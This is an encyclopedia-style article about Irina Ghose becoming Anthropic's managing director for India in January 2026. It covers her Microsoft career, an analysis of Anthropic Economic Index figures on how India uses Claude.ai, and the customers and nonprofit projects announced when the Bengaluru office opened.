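# Irina Ghose's appointment as Anthropic's managing director for India

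## The appointment: Anthropic, Irina Ghose and the job

On 16 January 2026 the American AI company Anthropic named Irina Ghose managing director for India. Ghose had left Microsoft the month before, after 24 years there, the last two and a half as managing director of Microsoft India. Anthropic was about to open its first office in India, in Bengaluru, the centre of the country's software industry, and presented the appointment as part of the preparations.

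The short announcement contained a paragraph on Ghose's record, statements from her and Chris Ciauri (Anthropic's managing director of international), a sentence on what the India team would do, and a closing note that India is the second-largest market for Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Kannan, in *Anthropic appoints Irina Ghose as Managing Director of India*, added that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would travel to India in February with several senior colleagues to open the office and attend the India AI Impact Summit, an international conference. The office opened that month, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens Bengaluru Office, Unveils Major Indian Partnerships Across Sectors* reports.

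### Anthropic and what it sells

Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements over AI safety. They included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president. The company is based in San Francisco and is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic says this legal form requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the benefit to the wider public.

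Anthropic was still a private company when it hired Ghose. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Appoints Irina Ghose as MD* reported that it had raised $27.4 billion by then and was negotiating a further round at a valuation of about $350 billion. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq ten months later, on 19 November 2026, during Ghose's first year in the job. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an initial public offering.

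Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models, which answer questions, write text and work with code. People use the models through several products, each with different paying customers.

Claude.ai is the chat service, available on the web and on phones. Anyone can use it free within limits. Individuals who want more use or the stronger models can buy a Pro, Max or Ultra plan, while organisations buy Team or Enterprise plans for their staff. Claude Code is a tool with which Claude writes and changes software. On Anthropic's price list of late 2026, it comes with every paid plan but not the free one. The API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. A bank that wants Claude inside its own app would use the API and pay by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, both for what it sends and for what Claude writes back.

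The difference between using Claude and paying for it matters a good deal in India. A student in Pune who asks the free service to find a bug adds to India's use of Claude.ai but not to Anthropic's income. A bank with an API contract does add to that income, but its API requests don't go through Claude.ai.

### The plan that Ghose inherited

Anthropic had announced its expansion into India three months before Ghose joined. In October 2025, the company's *Expanding global operations to India* set out a plan to open a Bengaluru office in early 2026, its second in the Asia-Pacific region after Tokyo. Deccan Herald's *Anthropic announces plans to open office in Bengaluru and hire local talent* reported on 8 October that Anthropic would also hire a local team.

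Amodei was in India that week. His programme included meetings with government officials, companies and possible partners, among them the conglomerate Reliance, according to Outlook Business' *After OpenAI and Google, Anthropic Plans India Foray with B’luru Office*. He also met the prime minister, Narendra Modi, who welcomed the expansion in a post of 11 October, reproduced in Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO meets PM Modi, announces plans to open office in Bengaluru* (2025).

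Amodei said Anthropic chose India for the scale of its technical talent and the government's commitment to spreading the benefits of AI throughout society. Anthropic said it would focus first on social uses in education, healthcare and agriculture, alongside partnerships with Indian companies, nonprofits and startups. It also promised better performance in Hindi and nearly a dozen other languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Urdu, which it expected to help the public sector adopt Claude.

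The commercial case in the same text was about programming. Anthropic named CRED, an Indian financial technology company, as a customer that relied on Claude for its most critical coding work. It also argued in October 2025 that Claude could "dramatically accelerate growth" in India's IT services industry, the firms that build and maintain software for mostly foreign clients. Anthropic was forecasting the effect of its own product, and in support it cited Claude Code, whose use had risen more than tenfold in the three months after its launch in May 2025. That figure was global and measured how fast programmers were adopting a new tool. It doesn't establish that the tool would make Indian IT services firms grow, since the tool can also do some of the work their clients pay them for.

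### Ghose's career

According to Outlook Business' short biography, Ghose studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (BHU) in Varanasi, one of India's selective public engineering schools, and took an MBA at XLRI, a business school in Jamshedpur. Anthropic says she has spent more than three decades building up technology businesses. Reuters' *Anthropic names Microsoft veteran Irina Ghose as India MD* reports that she spent 24 years at Microsoft, which suggests she joined around 2001 after some years of work elsewhere.

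Most of the work the biographies list from her time at Microsoft was in sales or close to it. She ran education and cloud sales businesses, and Kannan also lists enterprise solutions and "go-to-market strategy", which means deciding how a product reaches its customers. She became chief operating officer of Microsoft India and then, on 1 July 2023, managing director. ITVARnews' *Microsoft India Announces Elevations in the Leadership Team* (2023) describes the promotion as part of a wider reshuffle at the start of Microsoft's financial year. Sashi Sreedharan, the previous managing director, moved to a larger role in the company, and Navtez Bal, who had run the public sector business, took over from Ghose as chief operating officer.

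As managing director, by Anthropic's account, she led the adoption of AI by large customers in banking and financial services, healthcare, manufacturing and government. The press version of the announcement added technology services, a sector Anthropic had singled out in October. Anthropic gave no figures for contracts won, revenue or customers using AI. Her record therefore shows which industries and buyers she knows, but gives much less evidence of how well she sold to them.

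*Marathon runner for all seasons*, a profile in the Financial Express (Chowdhary, 2026), reports that Ghose runs marathons. While she was still chief operating officer at Microsoft, she told an interviewer that running them had taught her perseverance. The profile also presents her as believing that AI multiplies what women can do at work.

### Was she the head of Microsoft India?

Some of the coverage made Ghose's former job sound more senior than it was. People Matters' *Anthropic appoints Microsoft veteran Irina Ghose as India managing director*, for example, called her the "former Microsoft India chief". That description is easy to misread because Microsoft had two senior posts in India, and the press did not usually call the person in Ghose's post "chief".

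Anant Maheshwari was president of Microsoft India when Ghose became its managing director in July 2023. He resigned about a week later, after almost seven years at the company. NDTV's *Microsoft India Chief Anant Maheshwari Quits After 7 Years* (2023) called him chief in its headline and mentioned Ghose's promotion just below it. Business Standard also reported the two events separately, in successive weeks.

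Microsoft hired Puneet Chandok rather than promoting Ghose to succeed Maheshwari. Chandok had led Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, in India and South Asia. He became corporate vice president of Microsoft India and South Asia on 1 September 2023, as reported by Dixit (2023) in *Microsoft appoints Puneet Chandok as Corporate Vice President for India*. According to Businessworld's *Microsoft appoints Puneet Chandok to lead India operations* (2023), he took over Maheshwari's operational responsibilities. Ghose's territory was India, while Chandok's also included Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka.

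Ghose most likely ran Microsoft's business in India under a regional head who was also responsible for India. Anthropic and Reuters were therefore accurate in calling her the "former managing director of Microsoft India", whereas "former head of Microsoft India" is imprecise at best. She left a large, long-established organisation, where at least one executive in the same market was senior to her, for the top post in India at Anthropic, which had hardly any organisation there in January 2026.

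### What Anthropic hired her to do

Anthropic described the job by listing the India team's tasks. The team would work with policymakers and academic institutions, strengthen its ties with developers, and build partnerships with enterprises and other organisations that use AI on local problems. These tasks require different skills. Work with policymakers involves discussing rules for AI and the state's own use of it. Developers choose which company's models to build on, often long before their employers sign a contract. Enterprises provide the large contracts. The announcement contained no targets for any of these groups, so outsiders cannot judge the appointment against Anthropic's own figures.

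Ciauri was more specific about why Anthropic had picked Ghose, citing her "expertise in scaling technology businesses and driving enterprise transformation". Enterprise transformation is the industry's term for getting large organisations to reorganise their work around new software, which is roughly what Microsoft's cloud salespeople do. He also expected her to keep the company's approach "grounded in local insight".

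This suggests, though Anthropic did not say so, that the main aim was to sell Claude to large Indian organisations. In January 2026 the company was also advertising three mid-level jobs in AI sales in India, Outlook Business reported. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimated that enterprise customers and Claude Code, its tool for programmers, together bring in more than half of Anthropic's revenue. A student can subscribe to Claude.ai with a credit card, but the top Enterprise plan on Anthropic's price list comes with consultation, invoicing and better terms for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. Salespeople have to negotiate these contracts, usually with a purchasing department, where contacts built up over twenty years are useful.

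The choice is slightly odd, because the rank that Anthropic advertises for India is for its consumer service, while Ghose has spent her career selling to organisations. If the company had mainly wanted to turn India's many Claude.ai users into subscribers, someone from consumer internet or mobile payments would have been the more obvious choice. Perhaps Anthropic saw Claude's popularity among individual programmers as a way into the firms that employ them. That would fit with the October plan, but it is a guess.

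Some evidence counts against the enterprise reading. Policymakers and universities come first in Anthropic's list of tasks, and social uses came first in October. Ghose's years in Microsoft's education business and her work with government customers also suit that side of the job. Companies tend to choose country managers from sales whatever their other aims, so her appointment is weaker evidence of an enterprise focus than it would be if the usual candidate were a scientist or a former civil servant. Later hires support the enterprise reading a little. By August 2026 Anthropic had added a head of policy and external affairs, Amlan Mohanty, and a head of applied AI, Rajat Pandit. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, connected Pandit's appointment with the company's hope of moving Indian enterprises past experiments. With a specialist in charge of policy, Ghose presumably has more time for customers.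 The enterprise reading remains the better one, but it rests on Ghose's career, a sentence from Ciauri and three job advertisements.

### How Ghose describes India's role

In the January announcement, Ghose said that Indian organisations were "moving beyond experimentation toward applied AI", and that trust and safety mattered to them as much as innovation. She returned to this theme in September 2026, in a public conversation at the Global Fintech Fest, a financial technology conference. Business Standard's *India key to Anthropic's global strategy and AI playbooks* (2026) has the fullest account of that conversation.

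Her main claim there was that India is "very core" to what Anthropic is building, and not only because of its customers. She expects the company to learn in India how to apply AI in a given industry, record the method in what she called a playbook, and use it in other countries. As evidence, she said that Indian developers, at both big IT services companies and startups, had surprised Anthropic by how readily they experiment, and that they are among the first to try each new model or feature and send feedback. She gave no figures, and a country manager has good reason to praise a local audience. Still, her account is consistent with the large share of programming in Indian use of Claude.ai, which Anthropic had published before she arrived.

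She was more specific about enterprises. A couple of years earlier, she said, companies were mostly asking what they could do with AI at all. That had changed over the past nine months, roughly her time at Anthropic, because companies had seen more results. Banks, insurers and healthcare companies now wanted AI in places where it would make a "material difference", and several such uses had reached a mature stage of evaluation. A company that is evaluating a system has usually not yet rolled it out to all its customers or staff. In January Ghose had said Indian organisations were moving beyond experiments, yet by her own description a number of the important projects were still on trial in September. Both can be true, and banks and hospitals are probably sensible to move slowly.

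She also said that AI is taking over some of employees' routine work, and that employers now put more weight on judgement, problem-solving and curiosity, including the willingness to let go of what one knew before. In her banking example, people use their own judgement to define a good outcome and then work towards it with the model. This is a hopeful account from an executive of a company that sells the technology, and the change worries many people in India, where routine software and back-office work employs millions. She briefly addressed data, saying that customers in the industry require it to stay within national borders and that any deployment has to build in security, privacy and proper governance.

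In NDTV's *AI Isn't Just About Speed, Efficiency Isn't Enough* (2026), from the same day, Ghose argues more broadly that a good model does not guarantee good results by itself, and that India, with over a billion people, is where AI's value can be proven at scale. This is a reasonable argument for testing AI in India, because a service that works across so many languages and incomes will probably work in most places. But the population figure should not be read as the size of Anthropic's market, since not everyone in India will be a customer.

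### Mistakes in the coverage

The worst error in coverage of the appointment is in the first line of Outlook Business' *Anthropic Ropes in Microsoft ex-Executive Irina Ghose as Managing Director of India*, which calls India Anthropic's "largest market". The same article later correctly ranks India second for use of Claude.ai. Anthropic had placed India behind the United States in October 2025, and nothing in the January announcement changed that order.

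That article also places Anthropic's announcement of the Bengaluru office after Amodei's meeting with Modi, as if the meeting had led to it. But Deccan Herald had already reported the plan on 8 October, three days before Modi posted about the meeting.

Sources also differ on the dates of Ghose's last job at Microsoft. Outlook Business says she became managing director in June 2023, but the promotion took effect on 1 July. Reuters says she held the post for two years, but she held it from July 2023 to December 2025, which is nearly two and a half.

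A subtler error concerns India's rank. Anthropic's October ranking was by "consumer usage" of Claude, and in January the company wrote of a "market" for Claude.ai. Kannan turned this into the second-largest "user base", and by August Lakshmi T wrote of India's share of Anthropic's "customer base". Usage, users and customers are different quantities, because a country can have many users who each do little or a few who do a lot, and in either case most of them may pay nothing.

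## What "second-largest market" means: how India uses Claude

Anthropic's statement that India is the second-largest market for Claude.ai almost certainly comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports by the company's economists on who uses Claude and for what. The fourth report came out on 15 January 2026, the day before Anthropic named Ghose. Outlook Business' *India Becomes Second-Largest Claude.ai Market* traced the ranking to that report and described India as second for Claude.ai "usage".

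"Second-largest market" here refers to total use of the chat service. The Index counts conversations and has no figures on what users pay. By that count, India ranked second to the United States in August and November 2025. In November, it ranked 101st out of 116 countries in use per person.

### How Anthropic counts

The first three reports with country figures each used a random sample of about a million Claude.ai conversations from a single week. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sampled conversations from 4 to 11 August 2025 and left out those that Anthropic's systems had flagged as possible safety violations. The later samples came from 13 to 20 November 2025 and 5 to 12 February 2026.

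Anthropic places each conversation in a country by its IP address. Appel and colleagues dropped traffic from hosting services and from VPNs, which hide a user's location. This filter can't catch every misplaced user, so an engineer in Chennai who reaches Claude through a client's network in Texas may well count as a US user.

A person who starts ten chats in the sampled week has ten chances of entering the sample. Appel and colleagues say they found no substantial difference in past work when they sampled by user instead, but that finding was about the overall results, not India.

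To find out what people use Claude for, Anthropic has Claude match each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. A request to fix a bug falls under computer and mathematical occupations whether it comes from a professional programmer or a first-year student. The Index also sorts requests into narrower groups that Claude builds from the conversations, such as help with job applications.

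Anthropic gets other measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. Anthropic (2026) introduced most of them in the January report as "economic primitives". Claude estimates, for instance, how long a competent professional would need for the task without AI, how much freedom the user gave the model, and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal purposes. The researchers compared Claude's answers with a human's on a small set of conversations that Anthropic had permission to read because the users had sent feedback. They kept nine measures that they considered "directionally accurate", meaning that a higher score generally indicates more of what is being measured, but the number itself may be inaccurate. Comparisons between countries are therefore more reliable than any single value, as long as Claude makes the same kinds of mistakes about conversations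 from each country.

The samples behind the country figures cover the Free, Pro and Max plans but not Team and Enterprise. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) says that the separate API data have no breakdown by country. Much of Claude Code's traffic appears in the API data, so a startup that does all its work in Claude Code adds little or nothing to India's share. Growth in Anthropic's sales to large Indian organisations under Ghose wouldn't change the published ranking either.

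Anthropic evidently has some country data that it doesn't put in the Index. Before the company opened its Bengaluru office, Guillaume Princen, its head of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a developer event in the city that startups account for about a third of Claude Code conversations in India. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Is Now Claude's No. 2 Market and Its Most Technical* reported the remark. Storyboard18's *Claude AI sees 50% technical adoption in India, far above global average* turned the remark into a claim that a third of all Claude conversations worldwide take place in India. That would put India well ahead of the United States, although the same article ranks India second.

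### India's share in 2025

In the August 2025 sample, India had 7.2% of Claude.ai use, second to the United States with 21.6%. Brazil, Japan and South Korea followed with 3.7% each. India's share was a third of the US share and about twice that of each of the next three countries.

Anthropic's separate brief on India for the November sample puts India's share at 5.8%, still the second-largest. The brief also lists 58,098 conversations from India out of 975,160 worldwide, which works out to 6.0% rather than 5.8%.

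The mismatch probably comes from the total Anthropic used to calculate the percentage. An independent website for exploring the public data, also titled *Anthropic Economic Index*, lists 999,868 conversations in the whole November sample, and 58,098 is 5.8% of that. The other 24,708 are presumably conversations that Anthropic could not place in a country or chose to leave out. The website isn't fully reliable, since it labels an average of 3.09 hours as minutes, but its conversation count fits this explanation.

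The August figures seem to use the smaller kind of total. Appel and colleagues counted about 208,200 American conversations and reported them as 21.6% of the world total, which implies a total of around 964,000. Using the smaller kind of total for both periods, India's share fell from 7.2% to 6.0%, slightly less than the published figures suggest.

The drop was still real, because in a random sample of a million, chance would usually move India's share by no more than about 0.05 of a percentage point. But India's share could fall even if its use grew. If use worldwide grew by half in those three months and India's grew by a quarter, India's share would fall from 7.2% to 6.0%.

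Unlike the August sample, the November sample also included the expensive Max plan, whose subscribers are probably more common in richer countries. Another possible cause is that programmers were leaving the chat service for Claude Code, which would affect India more than most countries. This shift can't be the whole explanation, because coding kept moving out of Claude.ai over the winter while India's use per person rose.

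### Use per person

Large countries have large shares of almost everything. To adjust for this, Appel and colleagues introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index, or AUI:

AUI = a country's share of Claude.ai use ÷ its share of the working-age population

A country has an AUI of 1 when its share of Claude.ai use matches its share of the working-age population, meaning people aged 15 to 64. In August 2025, Israel had the highest AUI at 7.00, and the United States had 3.62. India had 0.27, so its use was about a quarter of what would be expected for its working-age population. Use per working-age person was about 13 times as high in the United States as in India.

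If 7.2% of use gives an AUI of 0.27, India must have about 27% of the working-age population that Anthropic counted (7.2 ÷ 0.27 = 26.7). That is more than India's share of the whole world's working-age population, which is a little under a fifth.

The explanation is that the total leaves out some countries. Anthropic's map of the AUI has a category for places where Claude is not available. China is the largest of these, with about as many working-age people as India, and leaving it out raises India's share to roughly 23%. Russia, Iran and other countries without the service presumably account for most of the rest. The American figures show the same effect. Dividing 21.6 by 3.62 gives the United States 6.0% of the counted population, but its true share of the world is nearer 4%.

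Dividing by the population of the whole world would raise India's AUI to about 0.38, but it would raise every other country's by the same proportion, so India's rank and the ratio of its AUI to that of the United States would not change.

India ranks 101st among the 116 countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample. Anthropic did not rank dozens of other countries, many of them small or poor, because they had too few conversations, so more than 15 countries may use Claude less per person than India does.

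Anthropic's main explanation for India's position is income. Across countries, Anthropic finds that a 1% higher GDP per person goes with a 0.7% higher AUI, so a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 60% more per person. The India brief says India's use fits this pattern and will probably stay concentrated unless incomes, digital infrastructure and awareness outside the IT sector improve.

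*What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), a reanalysis of the public November data, gives reasons to be careful with this. When countries are split into three equal groups by income, the relationship between income and use weakens in all of them. In the middle group, income explains only about 17% of the differences in use once one extreme case is removed. Education, internet access, language and the popularity of other chatbots could matter as much there. The last is a particular problem for treating the AUI as a measure of interest in AI, because someone in Lucknow who uses ChatGPT every day counts in this data as a person who doesn't use AI.

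### Is India still second?

The latest published Anthropic ranking that places India second uses data from November 2025. The March 2026 edition of the Index, which uses a February sample, discusses countries only in general terms (Anthropic, 2026). It reports that use per person had become slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries accounting for 48% of it, up from 45%. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026) reports that India had an AUI of 0.28 in that sample and ranked 98th out of 116, but doesn't give its share of world use.

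That share can be estimated from Australia's. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) gives Australia 1.6% of use and an AUI of 4.1 in February. India's AUI was about a fifteenth of Australia's, and judging by the August figures, India has about 56 times as many people of working age. Multiplying Australia's share by 56 and dividing by 15 gives India about 6%. A cruder method, multiplying India's AUI of 0.28 by the 26.7% from August, gives about 7.5%. The results probably differ because Anthropic changed how it counts populations or conversations between editions.

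| Sample | India's share of Claude.ai use | AUI | Rank per person | Rank by total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 7.2% | 0.27 | not published | 2nd |
| November 2025 | 5.8% | about 0.22 (calculated) | 101st of 116 | 2nd |
| February 2026 | about 6% to 7.5% (calculated) | 0.28 | 98th of 116 | almost certainly 2nd |

Even on the lower estimate, it is very unlikely that another country had overtaken India by February. Only Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada used Claude more per person than Australia, and all of them except the United States are too small to reach 6% of the world's use. Even at Australia's rate, Germany would have had just under 5% and the United Kingdom about 4%, so neither can have passed India. Japan and Brazil have enough people to have passed India, but each would have had to raise its August share by about two thirds in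 six months.

The available country rankings end in February. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and counted chats together with sessions in Cowork, a newer product for longer tasks. That edition covers what time of day people use Claude, what they produce with it and how they feel about their jobs, and its main chapters don't rank countries. In mid-November, Anthropic still gave 26 June as the date of the Index website's last update.

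India was second in consumer use of Claude.ai until at least February 2026. In August and October 2026, Anthropic called it only "one of" its largest markets. India may have slipped to third, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in the autumn and may have avoided giving a precise rank that investors could hold it to. It may also have been measuring markets by revenue, where India's place could be quite different.

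### What people in India use Claude for

Indians use Claude mainly for software work. In the November sample, software-related tasks made up 45.2% of the Indian conversations that Claude could match to an O*NET task. That was the highest share of any country, followed by Vietnam (42.1%) and Egypt (39.2%). The August report had put coding at over half of India's use and about a third of the world's. Princen gave similar figures in Bengaluru, about 50% for India and 30% for the world.

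Much of this is ordinary web and app work. In August, Indian users asked for help with app layout and styling 2.4 times as often as the world average. They asked for help debugging web applications, making mobile apps and building websites from scratch about 2.1 times as often.

By February the gap had narrowed a little, although the categories aren't identical. Business Today reports that web development was 1.9 times as common in India as worldwide, general programming 1.6 times and debugging 1.4 times. Web development was also the largest single kind of request, at 6.7% of Indian use, followed by academic help at 3.8%. The 6.7% covers one narrow group of requests, while the 45.2% covers a whole field of work. Help with CVs and job applications was 1.8 times as common as elsewhere, which suggests that many users are students or people looking for a better job.

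Claude use in India is also concentrated geographically. In November, Maharashtra accounted for 15.5% of it, Tamil Nadu for 13.2%, Karnataka for 12.7% and Delhi for 10.5%. Together they made up 51.9% of use, with about a fifth of India's people. Anthropic concludes that India's established technology workforce drives most of the use, which is plausible given how much of it is programming.

The details are less certain. The brief lists Hyderabad among the cities in these four places, but Hyderabad is in Telangana, which is not one of them. Delhi's share looks particularly high for a territory with less than 2% of the population. Some of that may be because users were placed in the wrong state, since IP addresses are less reliable for identifying states than countries and mobile networks can route a user's traffic through a distant city.

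The brief compares India with the world on several other measures, all from November:

| Measure | India | World |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 51.3% | 46.0% |
| Coursework | 20.9% | 19.3% |
| Personal use | 27.8% | 34.7% |
| Autonomy given to Claude (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.38 |
| Tasks a person could do without AI | 84.6% | 87.9% |
| Estimated time without AI | 3.8 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Estimated time with AI | 14.8 minutes | 15.4 minutes |

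Indians use Claude more for work and less for personal matters than the average user. India's high share of work is an exception to the pattern in Anthropic's January report, which found that work and personal use are both more common in richer countries and that only coursework is more common in poorer ones. Anthropic relates India's share to a global tendency for poorer countries to use Claude more for work and coursework, but given the January findings, programming is the more likely reason, because Claude classed 64% of software development requests worldwide as work.

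The autonomy score rates how far users let Claude make decisions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to an extreme degree). It doesn't measure how well the results turn out, so it can't support Anthropic's claim that embracing autonomy "appears to be serving Indian users well". Giving Claude more autonomy is also not unique to India. In the January report, countries with less use per person generally gave Claude more autonomy and longer tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that where few people use Claude, those who do are mostly technical users with demanding tasks. India fits that description well, and its averages will probably move towards the rest of the world's as more people there start using Claude.

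Claude estimated that a person could have done 84.6% of the Indian tasks alone, slightly below the world average. In its brief, Anthropic first interprets this, reasonably, as a sign that Indian users bring somewhat harder problems. But its conclusions reverse the finding, citing "frequent use for tasks humans could do alone" as evidence that users trust the model. The Indian prompts were only as sophisticated as the world average, requiring an estimated 12.2 years of schooling to understand.

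### The fifteenfold speedup

The most striking claim in the India brief is that Claude makes Indian users 15 times as fast, compared with 12 times for users worldwide. The arithmetic is correct, since 3.8 hours (228 minutes) without Claude divided by 14.8 minutes with it is 15.4. However, Claude estimated both times from the transcripts, and neither was measured directly.

Most of India's lead over the world comes from the first of those estimates. If Indian users had needed 15.4 minutes with Claude, like everyone else, their speedup would still have been 14.8. Their speedup is higher mainly because they bring tasks that Claude estimates would take a person longer.

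Some evidence supports the estimates. Anthropic says they correlate with the actual time people spent on software engineering tasks, which are common in India. A correlation means that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but it doesn't establish that 3.8 hours is the right length. If Claude overestimated the unaided time by a factor of two everywhere, the true figures would be about 7.5 for India and 6 for the world, and India would look just as far ahead.

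Failures are a bigger problem. Claude judged that 67% of all Claude.ai conversations in the November sample succeeded, but only 61% of those about software development did. If Indian tasks fail as often as software requests do worldwide, and users do the whole job by hand after each failure, the average time rises from 14.8 minutes to about 104 and the speedup falls from 15 times to 2.2 times. This estimate of the speedup is too low, because a failed answer is often partly useful and a second attempt may work. But the advertised figure is too high, because it counts every conversation as a finished task and leaves out the time people spend testing code or correcting a document after they close the chat.

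The brief also says that India is "already extracting significant value from AI". That may be true of the programmers in Bengaluru and Pune who use Claude every day. But the estimates describe tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, presumably because they expected it to help, so they can't be applied to a whole job, let alone to the Indian economy.

### Checks from outside Anthropic

All the available figures on how much India uses Claude originate with Anthropic. Anyone can download the summary data and redo the calculations, as in the reanalysis of the November figures. But the transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic assigned a conversation to the right country or whether Claude correctly classified it as work. Other sources estimate app downloads and spending rather than usage.

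The reanalysis did find one sign that some conversations had been assigned to the wrong country. Its author removed one extreme case, the Seychelles, where use per person was many times that of any similar country, plausibly because of VPN traffic that Anthropic's filter had missed. Such an error can greatly change the figures for a country of around 100,000 people, but it would take tens of thousands of misplaced conversations to change India's as much.

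## The Bengaluru office: team, first customers and nonprofit projects

Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office on Monday 16 February 2026, the day the India AI Impact Summit began in Delhi. Ghose, who had been managing director for a month, took charge of the office. Anthropic's first Asian office had opened in Tokyo in October 2025, according to Capacity's *Anthropic opens Bengaluru office to build strong AI partnerships* (2026).

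Anthropic began its announcement by saying that India is the second-largest market for Claude.ai, but most of the text was about organisations that build Claude into their own products or give Claude Code to their programmers. Apart from the IT services company Cognizant, Anthropic named seven companies and about ten nonprofits and similar organisations. A month is too short for Ghose to have won most of these customers or built most of these projects, so the announcement mainly describes what she inherited.

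### The team

Anthropic said it would hire local people for "a wide array of roles" but did not say how many. CRN Asia's *Anthropic opens India office as revenue doubles, enterprise adoption of Claude accelerates* lists enterprise sales, partnerships and technical jobs. The technical staff would mostly work with customers. Anthropic promised that the India team would help large companies and startups design, build and scale products that use Claude, which the industry calls applied AI.

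After appointing Ghose, Anthropic added Mohanty as head of policy in April and announced Pandit as head of applied AI on 13 August. Lakshmi T describes Pandit as an AI infrastructure executive. The office had been open for six months by then, so Anthropic had promised customers technical help in India well before it named someone to lead that work.

Anthropic was still recruiting for the same work in late November. Makhana Mornings' *What global AI companies are hiring for in India* (2026) describes a vacancy in Bengaluru for an "Applied AI Architect", who would help companies decide where to use Claude, connect it to their existing software, and write tests of how well it does their tasks. Anthropic calls this a pre-sales job, meaning much of the work comes before the customer signs. The architect would serve customers across the Asia-Pacific region as well as in India, so the size of the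 Bengaluru office only roughly indicates the size of Anthropic's Indian business. OpenAI was looking for a manager in the same city to hire and coach a team of such architects, which suggests the two companies are competing for the same few hundred or few thousand engineers with this experience.

These jobs involve selling and installing Claude rather than developing it. Anthropic plans to add local engineers at an applied AI lab. The lab is expected to start work in early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026).

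### The first customers

The table gives the seven companies in the February announcement, with the results that Anthropic reported for each.

| Company | Business | Use of Claude | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air India | Airline | Programmers write custom software with Claude Code | Faster and cheaper, no figures |
| CRED | Financial technology | Programmers use Claude Code | Features delivered twice as fast, test coverage 10% better |
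| Razorpay | Payments | AI in risk systems, decisions and operations | None |
| Swiggy | Food and grocery delivery | People order groceries and book restaurants through Claude | None |
| Rocket | Tool for building apps | Staff without technical training make apps and websites | Minutes or hours instead of weeks |
| Enterpret | Analysis of customer feedback | Its AI assistant runs on Claude, and its engineers use Claude Code | None |
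| Emergent | Tool for building apps | Built its product with Claude | $25 million in annual recurring revenue and two million users in under five months |

Air India is the only one of the seven that didn't start out as a technology company. The list has no bank, insurer, hospital group or manufacturer, although Ghose had promoted AI to those industries at Microsoft. Young technology companies often adopt a programming tool because their engineers already like it, and they need less persuading than a bank does. The gaps in the list suggest that Anthropic hired her to win customers in those industries, and new customers there would be better evidence of her performance than any of these seven.

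CRED's figures are the most specific. CRN Asia attributes them to CRED, which is plausible because the company holds the records, but Anthropic doesn't say who measured them or over what period. "Twice as fast" could mean that a typical feature took half as long to reach users, or that CRED released twice as many features in a month. Either could be partly due to smaller features or a larger team. To isolate the effect of Claude Code, CRED would have to give it to only some teams and compare similar work.

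Test coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during automatic tests. If CRED's tests covered 60% of its code before, a 10% improvement could mean 66% or 70%, depending on whether Anthropic means per cent or percentage points. Neither would guarantee better software, because a test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right, and an AI model can quickly write many such tests. Claude Code very likely helped CRED's engineers, but the claim that it doubled their speed appears in an announcement by Anthropic, which supplies the tool. Anthropic had also named CRED as a customer in October 2025, so the credit does not belong to Ghose or the new office.

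Emergent lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language. Anthropic says the company reached $25 million in annual recurring revenue and two million users in five months, with a product "built entirely with Claude". Annual recurring revenue is income from current subscriptions scaled up to a year. If Emergent's revenue grew steadily from nothing to that level, which is about $2.1 million a month, it took in about $5 million over the five months. The annual figure comes to $12.50 per user, so most users probably pay nothing. Still, this is remarkably fast growth and good evidence that a startup can build a popular product on Claude. It is weaker evidence of demand in India, because people anywhere can sign up.

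Anthropic is vaguer about Razorpay. It says in its announcement that Razorpay uses "AI" in its risk systems, which help decide whether a payment looks fraudulent, but doesn't mention Claude in that sentence. Anthropic lists Razorpay among the organisations building on Claude, so Razorpay presumably uses Claude for some of this work, possibly alongside other models. CRN Asia reported outright that Razorpay was embedding Claude.

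Enterpret's dependence on Claude is clearer. Its technology chief, Arnav Sharma, calls Claude "core infrastructure for us, not just a tool" in the longer version of the press release, which Analytics Insight reproduces in *Anthropic opens Bengaluru office and announces new partnerships across India*. The company's assistant, Wisdom, uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers AI models to businesses. Enterpret would have to test and adjust Wisdom again before replacing Claude with a competitor's model, so it is a steadier customer than someone with a monthly subscription.

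Swiggy's arrangement, by contrast, brings its service into Claude. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Swiggy runs a server that accepts certain requests, such as finding a product or placing an order. When someone asks Claude for groceries, Claude sends the request to that server and gets back a result it can use. Anthropic has donated the standard to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software, so other chatbots can connect to services in the same way. That helps MCP spread (India's statistics ministry has an MCP server for official data), but it also means Swiggy's customers have no particular reason to stay with Claude.

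### Schools, courts and farms

Anthropic had promised in October 2025 to put social uses first in India, and the education work was the furthest along when the office opened. Pratham, one of the country's largest education nonprofits, was testing the Anytime Testing Machine, a tool that uses Claude to help students practise for exams, with 1,500 students in 20 schools. It planned to reach 100 schools by the end of 2026.

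A second version was for Second Chance, Pratham's programme for women who dropped out of school. Anthropic says Pratham adapted the tool for "over 5,000 learners" there, more than three times the number in the school pilot. That figure may count everyone in the programme, not only the women who had used the tool by February.

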